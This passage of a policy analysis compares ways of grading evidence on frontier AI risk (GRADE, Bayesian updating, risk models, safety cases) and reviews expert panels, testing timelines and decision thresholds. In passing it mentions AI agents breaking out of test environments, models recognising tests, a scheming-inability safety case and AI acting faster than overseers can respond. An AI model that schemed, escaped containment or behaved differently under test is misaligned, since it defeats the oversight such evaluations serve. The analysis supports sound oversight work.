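Some of GRADE's finer rules suit AI better than its starting points do. For example, when an effect appears despite a known bias that would have hidden it, raters have no reason to lower the grade for that bias. Weak elicitation can hide a model's capability, so it is a reason to lower the grade of a test that finds no capability, but not of one that does.

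GRADE also allows high certainty without a comparison group when a harm occurs almost only in people who had the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of bleeding and perforation after colonoscopy, for which a database of more than 97,000 patients provided evidence as good as a trial's. By the same reasoning, establishing that AI agents have broken out of a test environment does not require a control group.

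The rules on publication bias are a useful warning. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency considered 38 positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 as though they were positive. Investigators could discover this because they had a list of every registered trial, but outsiders have no such list of an AI developer's internal tests.

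### How far GRADE raters agree

Researchers often measure agreement between raters with kappa, a statistic that equals 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* reports kappas from 0 to 0.82 for an early pilot in which 17 people rated 12 sets of evidence.

Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers grade the evidence in three medical reviews. For the overall grade, agreement between reviewers (kappa) was 0.44 in the first review and 0.18 in the third. In the second, where kappa could not be calculated, the reviewers gave the same grade 58% of the time. Some of the disagreement was about the scale itself, because some reviewers thought any evidence at all deserved at least "low".

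The reviewers had particular trouble agreeing on precision, with a kappa of about 0.2 in all three reviews. However, a later summary of the research, *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, lists imprecision among the criteria rated more consistently and describes indirectness as the one that requires the most judgement. Hartling's team struggled most when the studies had not been pooled into one estimate and when there was no agreed threshold for an important effect. People grading evidence on AI risk usually face both problems. In the novice example, indirectness and imprecision decide the grade, so I expect these raters to disagree at least as much as Hartling's did.

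Fixed rules can make ratings more consistent without making them correct. Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, turned GRADE into a checklist and had software calculate the grade from the answers. Two people using the tool on the same studies reached a kappa of 0.79, but kappa between the tool and an experienced GRADE rater was only 0.35, even after the researchers had adjusted the software.

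In the same comparison, the human rater tended to ignore any flaw too small to lower the grade by a whole level, while the software counted every flaw and usually gave a lower grade. A body of evidence with a slight problem in all five areas could therefore keep a high grade under manual rating.

### Updating a probability

Bayesian updating avoids jumps between grades by expressing confidence as a probability. An assessor starts with a probability that the claim is true, called the prior, and revises it according to how much more or less likely each new result would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

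Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A capable model would fail a certain test 20% of the time, perhaps because of a poor prompt, and an incapable one would fail 95% of the time. Among 1,000 such models, 20 of the 100 capable ones and 855 of the 900 incapable ones would fail. If we know only that a model failed, the chance that it is capable is 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%.

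A second, independent test with the same error rates would leave 4 capable models and about 812 incapable ones that had failed both. The probability that a model failing both tests is capable would fall to about 0.5%. But if the second test shares all the weaknesses of the first, such as the same faulty tool, every model that failed the first test also fails the second. There are still 20 capable models among 875, and the probability stays at 2.3%.

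Most pairs of tests lie somewhere in between. If a capable model that failed the first test had a 60% chance of failing the second, the probability would fall to about 1.5%.

When assessors count dependent evidence as independent, the error grows quickly with each result. If a model failed what is really the same test ten times, an assessor who multiplied the results as if they were independent would put the chance of a dangerous capability at about one in 50 million. The correct figure would still be 2.3%, the same as after one failure.

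Dependence between pieces of evidence is easy to miss in a long report. Ten benchmarks may use the same scaffold or come from the same team, and a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. Repeated citation causes the same problem. If a system card reports a test, a synthesis report cites the system card and a newspaper cites the synthesis report, a policymaker who reads all three has evidence from only one test.

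Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for what a second piece of evidence adds:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence raises the probability of a claim most when it would be surprising given the first piece alone but likely if the claim were also true. If the first piece already guarantees the second, the second adds nothing. A regulator can therefore learn more from one different kind of test than from several more of the same kind.

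The prior matters as well. After the first failed test, an assessor who had started at 10% would be at 2.3%, while one who had started at 50% would be at about 17%. In both cases, the test cut the odds of capability to about a fifth of their previous value. If assessors report this factor separately, readers can apply it to their own priors.

A strong conclusion may depend more on what the assessor believed before testing than on the evidence. For example, an assessor who was already 90% sure that a model lacked a capability might become 97.7% sure after the model failed a test. If the model had passed instead, the assessor's probability that it was capable would have risen from 10% to 64%.

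The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to find. To measure how often models capable of making weapons fail a test, evaluators would need a collection of models known to have that capability, and nobody has one. In practice, the 20% in this example would be an expert's guess.

### Quantitative risk models

Some researchers extend this approach from one capability to the whole path from a model to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to divide a misuse scenario into parts, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and link each part to a measure of what AI can do. Experts then estimate the value of each part at different levels of AI capability, giving a best guess and a range. They discuss their answers and estimate again.

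*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cyberattacks. Its models start from the risk without AI and estimate how AI changes it. They represent each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, with probabilities attached. A computer samples values from the network many times to produce a range of possible harm.

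Suppose criminals attempt ten attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of causing $20 million in damage, for an expected loss of $10 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15 and the chance of success to 7%, the expected loss rises to $21 million. Because the calculation is divided into parts, a regulator who doubts the total can see whether to question the estimated number of attempts or the estimated chance of success.

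The weak point is converting a benchmark score into a real attacker's chance of success, which depends on expert judgement. If the experts base several estimates on the same benchmark, an error in it affects all of them. Statistical tools called copulas can represent such links between estimates, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains, but someone still has to estimate how strong the links are. A risk model may also produce a precise-looking total while omitting the scenario that happens.

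### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the reasoning that leads from evidence to a conclusion about safety. One common notation separates claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. The main claim might be that releasing a model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Writers divide this claim into narrower ones until each can be supported directly with evidence.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help with a dangerous task because it failed all 50 attempts at a harmless version. Reviewers could contradict the claim directly with a transcript of the model helping with the dangerous task elsewhere. They could discredit the evidence by showing that a tool was broken during the test. Or they could accept the test result but argue that the harmless task is much harder than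 the dangerous one, so the result does not support the claim.

Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of a cyber safety case. In this method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong), and finally judge whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. They can also assign a probability to each part of the argument and combine these probabilities.

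The example was a claim that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven parts, including that monitoring would detect the attack within a day and that executives would shut the model down. Each part had an illustrative probability of 60% to 90%, and multiplying these gave about 17% confidence in the whole claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 100%, gave zero.

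Reaching 95% confidence overall would require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts. It is hard to imagine anyone being that sure of what executives would do under commercial pressure, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts.

Multiplying the parts' probabilities is correct only if the parts are independent, and here the same staff and budget might support several of them. Barrett and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of the cautious method, but the method's lower limit holds without it, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the parts' separate chances of failing.

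Both methods give lower scores to more thorough arguments, because every extra step a writer spells out adds a little doubt. A developer could therefore raise its score by leaving steps out. Barrett and colleagues note that assessors can adjust the figures by hand to compensate, though doing so makes the result more subjective.

Confidence can rise when two separate arguments support the same claim. If each has an 80% chance of being sound and either would be enough, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%, provided they don't share a flaw. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a case of this kind, which relies on human oversight and other safeguards as well as on limits to what the AI can do. Many doubts that would defeat an argument based only on those limits are therefore less serious. The paper's table of defeaters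 still lists an unresolved concern that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond.

### Why assessors reach different confidence figures

Two assessors can read the same safety case and assign very different probabilities. They may divide the argument into different steps or disagree about a future event that no test can measure. Assurance 2.0 does not specify how experts should arrive at their probabilities or how much evidence is enough. It is also unsettled whether answering an objection should return confidence to its earlier level or raise it further.

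Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had negative views of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who set out Assurance 2.0, advise using the totals mainly for comparison. In the seven-day example, resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about shutdown would raise it only to 20%. A developer can use that comparison to decide to work on detection first, even if none of the three figures is reliable on its own.

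Barrett and colleagues tried replacing human experts with a language model to make the estimates more reproducible. They used a Delphi procedure, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst to fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The copies produced estimates for up to five rounds, stopping earlier if the estimates were close together.

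The researchers first tried the procedure on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities were better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened. The procedure then estimated how likely each of eight objections to the cyber safety case was to hold up. Repeated runs gave similar estimates, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points.

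There are good reasons to be cautious about this proposal:

- Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts.
- The final average gives more weight to simulated experts whose answers change least between rounds, which may reward stubbornness as much as knowledge.
- Good calibration does not guarantee useful answers. The procedure rated seven of the eight objections between 62% and 73%, which hardly helps a developer decide which is most serious.
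- Success on general forecasting questions may not carry over to technical judgements about AI, and a developer that used its own model would have a conflict of interest.

Barrett and colleagues themselves suggest combining the model's estimates with those of human experts. Medical researchers are considering a similar division of work. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GRADE Working Group is developing an automated rater called GRADErater. In an article for the EBHC Conference, members of the Core GRADE group argue that language models cannot yet replace deliberation about context, and that a human reviewer must still specify and check much of the work.

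### What each method shows a regulator

| Method | What a regulator can see | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | Why raters raised or lowered the grade | Small doubts that add up, and differences among bodies of evidence that all rate very low |
| Bayesian updating | The starting probability and how far each result moved it | Shared weaknesses between tests, and guesses behind the error rates |
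| Quantitative risk model | Which factor contributes most to the estimated harm | Missing scenarios, and weak links between benchmarks and real attacks |
| Safety case | Each step from evidence to conclusion, with the known doubts | Doubts that nobody recorded, and how much confidence the whole case deserves |

A safety case probably gives a regulator that can demand documents the most to question, because an official can challenge one step without redoing the whole assessment. The developer still has to say how confident it is in its claims. An outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals by deception, found no analysis of how much confidence the claims needed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask the developer how confident it is in the main claim,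 or at least which parts it considers weakest, and ideally form their own view before reading the answer.

A confidence figure alone would not be enough. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate these figures to create an illusion of rigour. It proposes a standard record for each doubt, listing its possible impact and the reasons for including or dismissing it. A regulator could then check whether the developer had answered an objection or only marked it as resolved.

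Much of the existing formal scoring of AI companies concerns their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety frameworks and supports each of its 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Those scores show how well a company's plan meets the criteria, but not whether its latest model is dangerous. Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (2026) is more relevant to grading evidence because it offers a template for checking the evidence behind developers' published safety claims.

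In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases. A common standard may be hard to write while the science is unsettled. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI and note that most existing AI risk standards were meant for narrower systems.

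In the meantime, Barrett and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers four separate ratings: quality of the evidence, quality of the argument, degree of scientific agreement, and numerical confidence. In their example, numerical confidence is low, and they expect this would lead an official to ask why.

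## How expert panels reach a conclusion by a deadline

An expert panel has to turn graded evidence into statements its members can accept, usually by a date someone else chose. Governments want findings in time for a summit or a UN meeting, and this determines when the panel reports. The time evaluators have to test a model before its public release is also limited, because developers choose their own launch dates.

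Nobody coordinates the publication of expert reports with the release of new AI models. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out on 3 February, in time to inform that month's AI summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 two days later.

### How long evaluators get with a model

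Developers often don't publish how long outside testers had to test a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the pseudonymous author miclchen, collects the testing periods that system cards and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did the research and the author spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

| Model and launch | Evaluator | Documented time |
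|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
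| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice, which miclchen quotes, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and testing methods. None of these periods is that long. GPT-5 comes closest, because METR received a first version four weeks before launch, although testing took three weeks. The records are also imprecise. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks, which agree only if OpenAI counted working days.

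The table omits many models, and evaluators may have had more or less time with those, so it cannot show an industry average. In April 2025, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gave the earlier period as six months, for GPT-4. OpenAI insisted that it still prioritised safety, through automated tools and tests on near-final models. Automation can shorten some of the work, such as running and scoring benchmarks, but not the eight weeks that novices spent in the laboratory in the 2025 biology trial, which is longer than any period in the table.

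Short evaluation periods harm elicitation most. METR's full process usually takes at least one to two weeks, so a team with three working days has to omit part of it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make an evaluation less rigorous and reduce confidence in it.

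An evaluator can also decline to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, received two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. A rushed reassurance might have been worse for officials than having no finding from Apollo.

More testing time before launch would not catch every problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes an earlier wait, before the developer uses a new version internally. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of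 each version with an auditor and could use that version only for safety testing during the wait, which would initially last ten days and might later rise to 90.

Evaluators can also set their own dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used the same window for all four, from 16 February to 16 March, rather than the days before any one company's launch.

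### The *International AI Safety Report*: the Chair decides

Much of what evaluators produce in those short periods later reaches the panels that write synthesis reports. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* went through these stages, as Bengio and colleagues describe them:

1. A team of more than 30 people wrote drafts, using evidence published before December 2025.
2. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts.
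3. The team put the drafts together. The advisory panel nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then commented on the whole.
4. The writers and the Chair considered the comments and adopted those they thought appropriate.

Reviewers often disagree with the writers or with one another. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the Chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus, and the panel meets at least twice. If it cannot agree, the Chair makes the final decision, including on the wording. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules covered only the first report, in its interim version of May 2024 and its full version of January 2025, and called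 for a review before any later one.

A panel with this procedure can always finish on time because one person can end any dispute, but readers then depend heavily on that person's judgement. The rules give the footnote option only to the government nominees, not to the writers, who have spent the most time with the evidence. A nominee may also hesitate to dissent publicly from a project that their government supports. The lack of a footnote is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed. The UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), publishes reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, but the 2024 rules do not require this.

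In the January 2025 edition, the contributors acknowledged in general terms that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them.

#### What counts as a high-quality source

The 2024 rules allowed work that had not been through peer review, since the field moves too fast to wait for it, but told the writers to cite "only high-quality sources". Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, lists six indicators of quality:

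- the work makes an original contribution that advances the field
- it deals comprehensively with earlier research and interprets it accurately
- it discusses possible objections in good faith
- it describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically
- it highlights the limits of those methods
- it has been influential among scientists

These indicators are a reasonable description of a good academic paper, but they leave the writers a lot of discretion. A source does not have to meet any set number of them, and none concerns who funded the work or whether anyone has repeated it. Influence is an awkward test in this field because the most relevant result may be three weeks old, and people can cite a weak result very often. Both editions mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, so a careful reader can see which evidence comes from them. But unlike a GRADE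 rating, the list does not show how much weight the writers gave each source they included.

#### Late evidence

Work on the January 2025 edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note ahead of the key findings. He acknowledged that o3 had made a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach, and advised readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessments were written. He also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI yet had information on how o3 performed in the real world, and that nothing confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

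The note was a sensible use of the Chair's authority, because another round of review could have delayed the report past the Paris summit in February. But it was only a warning at the front of the document, so an official who turned straight to the chapter on cyberattacks would have found an assessment that predated o3.

The team introduced Key Updates, shorter reports between the yearly editions, to cover later developments. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), explains that important changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. Over the previous year, the best 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours. The best models had gone from solving about 40% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, to solving over 60%. That update appeared on 15 October 2025, and another, on risk management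 and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

The updates narrowed the gap but did not close it, because October was still nine months after the January edition. The evidence in the 2026 edition is now a year old.

### The UN panel: "broad consensus" in 120 days

The UN's scientific panel had to invent its procedure while writing its report. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recounts in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The resolution does not specify how the panel should set its rules, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to work that out.

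The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Their later work included a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after the first meeting, so that governments would have it for the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

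An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years and its counterpart on biodiversity takes three, according to Oweke. Those panels use the time to review their drafts repeatedly. An AI report on that schedule would be useless, but nobody has yet worked out a good replacement. United Nations University (2025) noted that AI needs faster reporting, which traditional panels have not fully developed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described its report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so much of the outside scrutiny will come after publication. The panel plans shorter briefs on particular topics, and its *Preliminary Report* links the next annual report to the second Dialogue, in May 2027.

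The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes a disclaimer that its content represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The disclaimer does not specify how many members must agree for a broad consensus, so readers cannot tell how many doubted a particular finding.

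The panel could have had a stated rule for approving its conclusions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested notes of dissent, and an advisory council that would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by a two-thirds majority. The EU's scientific panel needs a simple majority to issue a formal alert. Votes do not settle scientific questions, but when the threshold is published, readers know the minimum support behind a statement.

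#### The criticism, and what the list of evidence gaps answers

A week after the panel's report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, yet its report offers a "smoothed broad consensus". They think 40 experts from different disciplines and regions should be expected to disagree, and that a panel is valuable largely because it can show where and why. Dignum does not oppose such panels, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

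Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel chose its evidence and its priorities. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies on benchmark scores and on an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Tucker and colleagues call such evidence developer-produced or "developer-adjacent" and ask how the panel corrected for it. They could not tell why the panel gave more space to catastrophic risks than to the harms of existing systems.

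The panel was able to reach a conclusion by its deadline partly because it listed, in the report's last chapter, seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include the effect of AI on jobs and productivity, the misuse of biology and chemistry, environmental costs, and whether existing governance measures work. The panel explains that productivity forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create.

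However, a list of evidence gaps doesn't show where members read the same evidence differently. The entry on biological weapons, for example, treats as established that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy them, and leaves open only how large the risk is. Given the mixed results of the 2025 novice trial, well-informed members could easily disagree about whether AI is having that effect, without readers ever learning of it.

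The criticism about independence is harder to assess. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The report lists its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't give amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. In favor of the panel's independence, its findings need no approval from governments or the UN, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line. The staff who help with drafting also report to the panel on matters of substance.

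The panel could adopt three of the five proposed remedies on its own: publish a method for reaching conclusions, publish records of its deliberations, and present competing views in calibrated language, with the basis for each. The other two, stronger rules on interests and funding and a separation between the panel and its UN secretariat, would depend on the member states and the UN.

### SAGE in March 2020

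These problems are worse for a panel that has days rather than months. In a crisis, Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives ministers a single agreed view of the science. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, co-chaired it.

SAGE's minutes for 13 March 2020 record that members agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. They also record that data were reaching the modellers five to seven days late, and that Britain had more cases than SAGE had expected. Three days later SAGE changed its advice and called for more social distancing as soon as possible. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

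The delay mattered because the epidemic was growing fast. On 16 March SAGE thought cases might be doubling every five to six days. A week later it estimated that the number of intensive care patients was doubling every three to four days. A week's wait multiplies infections by about 2.4 if they double every five and a half days, and by four if they double every three and a half. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report (2025) cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England during the first wave.

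The unanimous prediction was defensible, and Britain did have a second wave. But agreement about what would happen later seems to have drawn attention away from whether suppression would gain valuable time. In *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021), two House of Commons committees found "a degree of groupthink" in the consensus between advisers and government, and thought it had left Britain less open to the approaches of East and Southeast Asian countries. Scientists outside the group could do little to correct this, because the government did not publish the group's minutes until late May.

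The deadline does not fully explain the groupthink. The Inquiry's first report (2024) also found it in the years of planning before the pandemic, when nobody was in a hurry. Advisers had lacked the freedom to dissent, and outsiders had not challenged them enough. The report recommended regular use of "red teams", outside experts whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. Time pressure probably made an existing habit more harmful. SAGE also deserves credit for reversing its advice within three days, which a slower body could not have done.

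SAGE's modelling subgroup later showed that a panel can work quickly without forcing early agreement. Several university teams separately estimated how many people each infected person was infecting. The subgroup combined their figures, and from May 2020 the government regularly published the result as a range.

### Asking experts separately

Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine experts' estimates. Its main safeguard is that each expert answers in private before hearing the others, so a confident or senior colleague can't set the figure for everyone.

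In the Delphi procedure, which Barrett and colleagues tried with copies of a language model, experts give their answers, see an anonymous summary that often includes reasons, and then revise. The RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s. In an early exercise, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. The highest answer was a hundred times the lowest at first and about twice the lowest by the end. Nobody could check whether the group had moved closer to the truth. This is a general difficulty with Delphi, since people may revise simply because they are in the minority.

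Other studies used questions with known answers. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed them and found that Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and the same in two. Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and the same in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured methods.

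The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows open discussion but does not ask experts to agree. Each expert first researches the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies between the two limits. A facilitator then helps the group compare answers and makes sure everyone has understood the question the same way. The experts revise their estimates in private, and the facilitator averages the results.

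Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA on 14 future events and measurements at the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, worked with them remotely, and waited for the outcomes. A group's combined judgement almost always outperformed the judgements of its individual members, and discussion improved the estimates further, partly by removing ambiguities in the questions. A panel of forty busy people who mostly meet online could follow the same procedure.

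#### Weighting experts by their record

Both procedures usually give each expert an equal say. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty well. Experts first answer about ten "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

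Each expert's weight is the product of two scores, calibration and information. Calibration measures how well the expert's ranges match the answers. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should miss about once, and would miss five or more times in only about 0.2% of cases, so an expert with five misses would get little or no weight. The information score rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

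Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions in each study and used them to predict the answers to the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. However, Cooke was testing his own method, and an earlier check on fewer studies by Robert Clemen (2008) found no reliable advantage.

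Good seed questions are hard to find for AI risk. Organisers could use benchmark results that are about to come out, or trials still in progress. The 2025 novice trial would have made a good seed question, since experts had predicted a clear benefit from AI that the completion rates did not show. A panel would need about ten such questions. Even then, someone who predicts laboratory trials well may have no special skill at estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

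#### Five estimates and one figure

After collecting the estimates, a panel has to decide how to combine them. Suppose five experts put the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack within a year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median, or middle value, is 5%, while the mean is 15.6%.

Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds instead. Converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), gives about 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1. Their geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, about 0.077. Dividing 0.077 by 1.077 converts this back to a probability of about 7%.

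None of these is the correct summary in every case, and they react differently when one expert takes a more extreme view:

| Estimates | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 20 and 50% | 5% | 15.6% | 7.2% |
| The lowest falls to 0.01% | 5% | 15.4% | 3.0% |
| The highest rises to 90% | 5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |

Neither change affects the median. This protects the panel from an eccentric member, but it also discounts a member who has noticed something the others missed. The mean depends mostly on the highest estimates. Using it makes sense if each expert is equally likely to have the right picture of the world and the panel cannot tell which one does. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to estimates near zero, and a single answer of exactly 0% would make the result zero.

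Cooke's weights would give a different result. If only the experts who said 5% and 20% did well on the seed questions, and the first earned twice the weight of the second, the combined figure would be 10%.

A panel should therefore choose its formula before it sees the estimates, so that members can't argue for whichever formula gives the figure they prefer. If a government had decided to act at 12%, only the mean, out of the four figures, would trigger action. The panel can also publish all five estimates with the experts' reasons. Officials would then see that two of the five experts put the risk at 20% or more, and could ask those two what they know.

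## When evidence is judged enough to act on

Suppose a panel's combined estimate of the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack is 7%. That may be enough for a government to demand documents from the developer, but not enough to take the developer's model off the market. Withdrawing the model needlessly would cut off everyone who uses it, whereas an unnecessary demand for documents would only waste some staff time.

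### The decision threshold

A government can make two mistakes. It can act when there is no danger, at a cost of C1, or fail to act when there is, at a cost of C2. If the probability of danger is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C1 and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C2. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If failing to act would cost nine times as much as acting needlessly, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. With invented costs, the panel's 7% leads to a different decision for each action:

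| Action | C2 as a multiple of C1 | Threshold | Decision at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | 99 | 1% | Act |
| Require extra safeguards | 19 | 5% | Act |
| Withdraw the model | 4 | 20% | Don't act |

C2 is the harm that the action would have prevented, minus the cost of the action. Suppose an attack would do $100 million of damage, and safeguards cost $10 million whether or not the danger is real. If the safeguards are certain to stop the attack, leaving them out when the danger is real costs a net $90 million, and the threshold is 10%. If they have only an even chance of stopping it, the net cost is $40 million and the threshold rises to 20%. If they would not prevent any of the damage, no probability of danger justifies them.

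People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. An official who thinks a missed attack is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards will act when the probability of an attack reaches 5%, while a colleague who thinks it is four times as bad will wait until it reaches 20%. More testing won't settle their disagreement, because it is about how to weigh deaths against lost research or sales.

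The probability may also be in doubt. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probabilities. In the example with fully effective safeguards, this rule always means adding them, even if the chance of an attack is one in a million. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, considered minimax far too cautious as a general policy. He accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but noted that nobody had worked out when.

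### Whether experts should set the threshold

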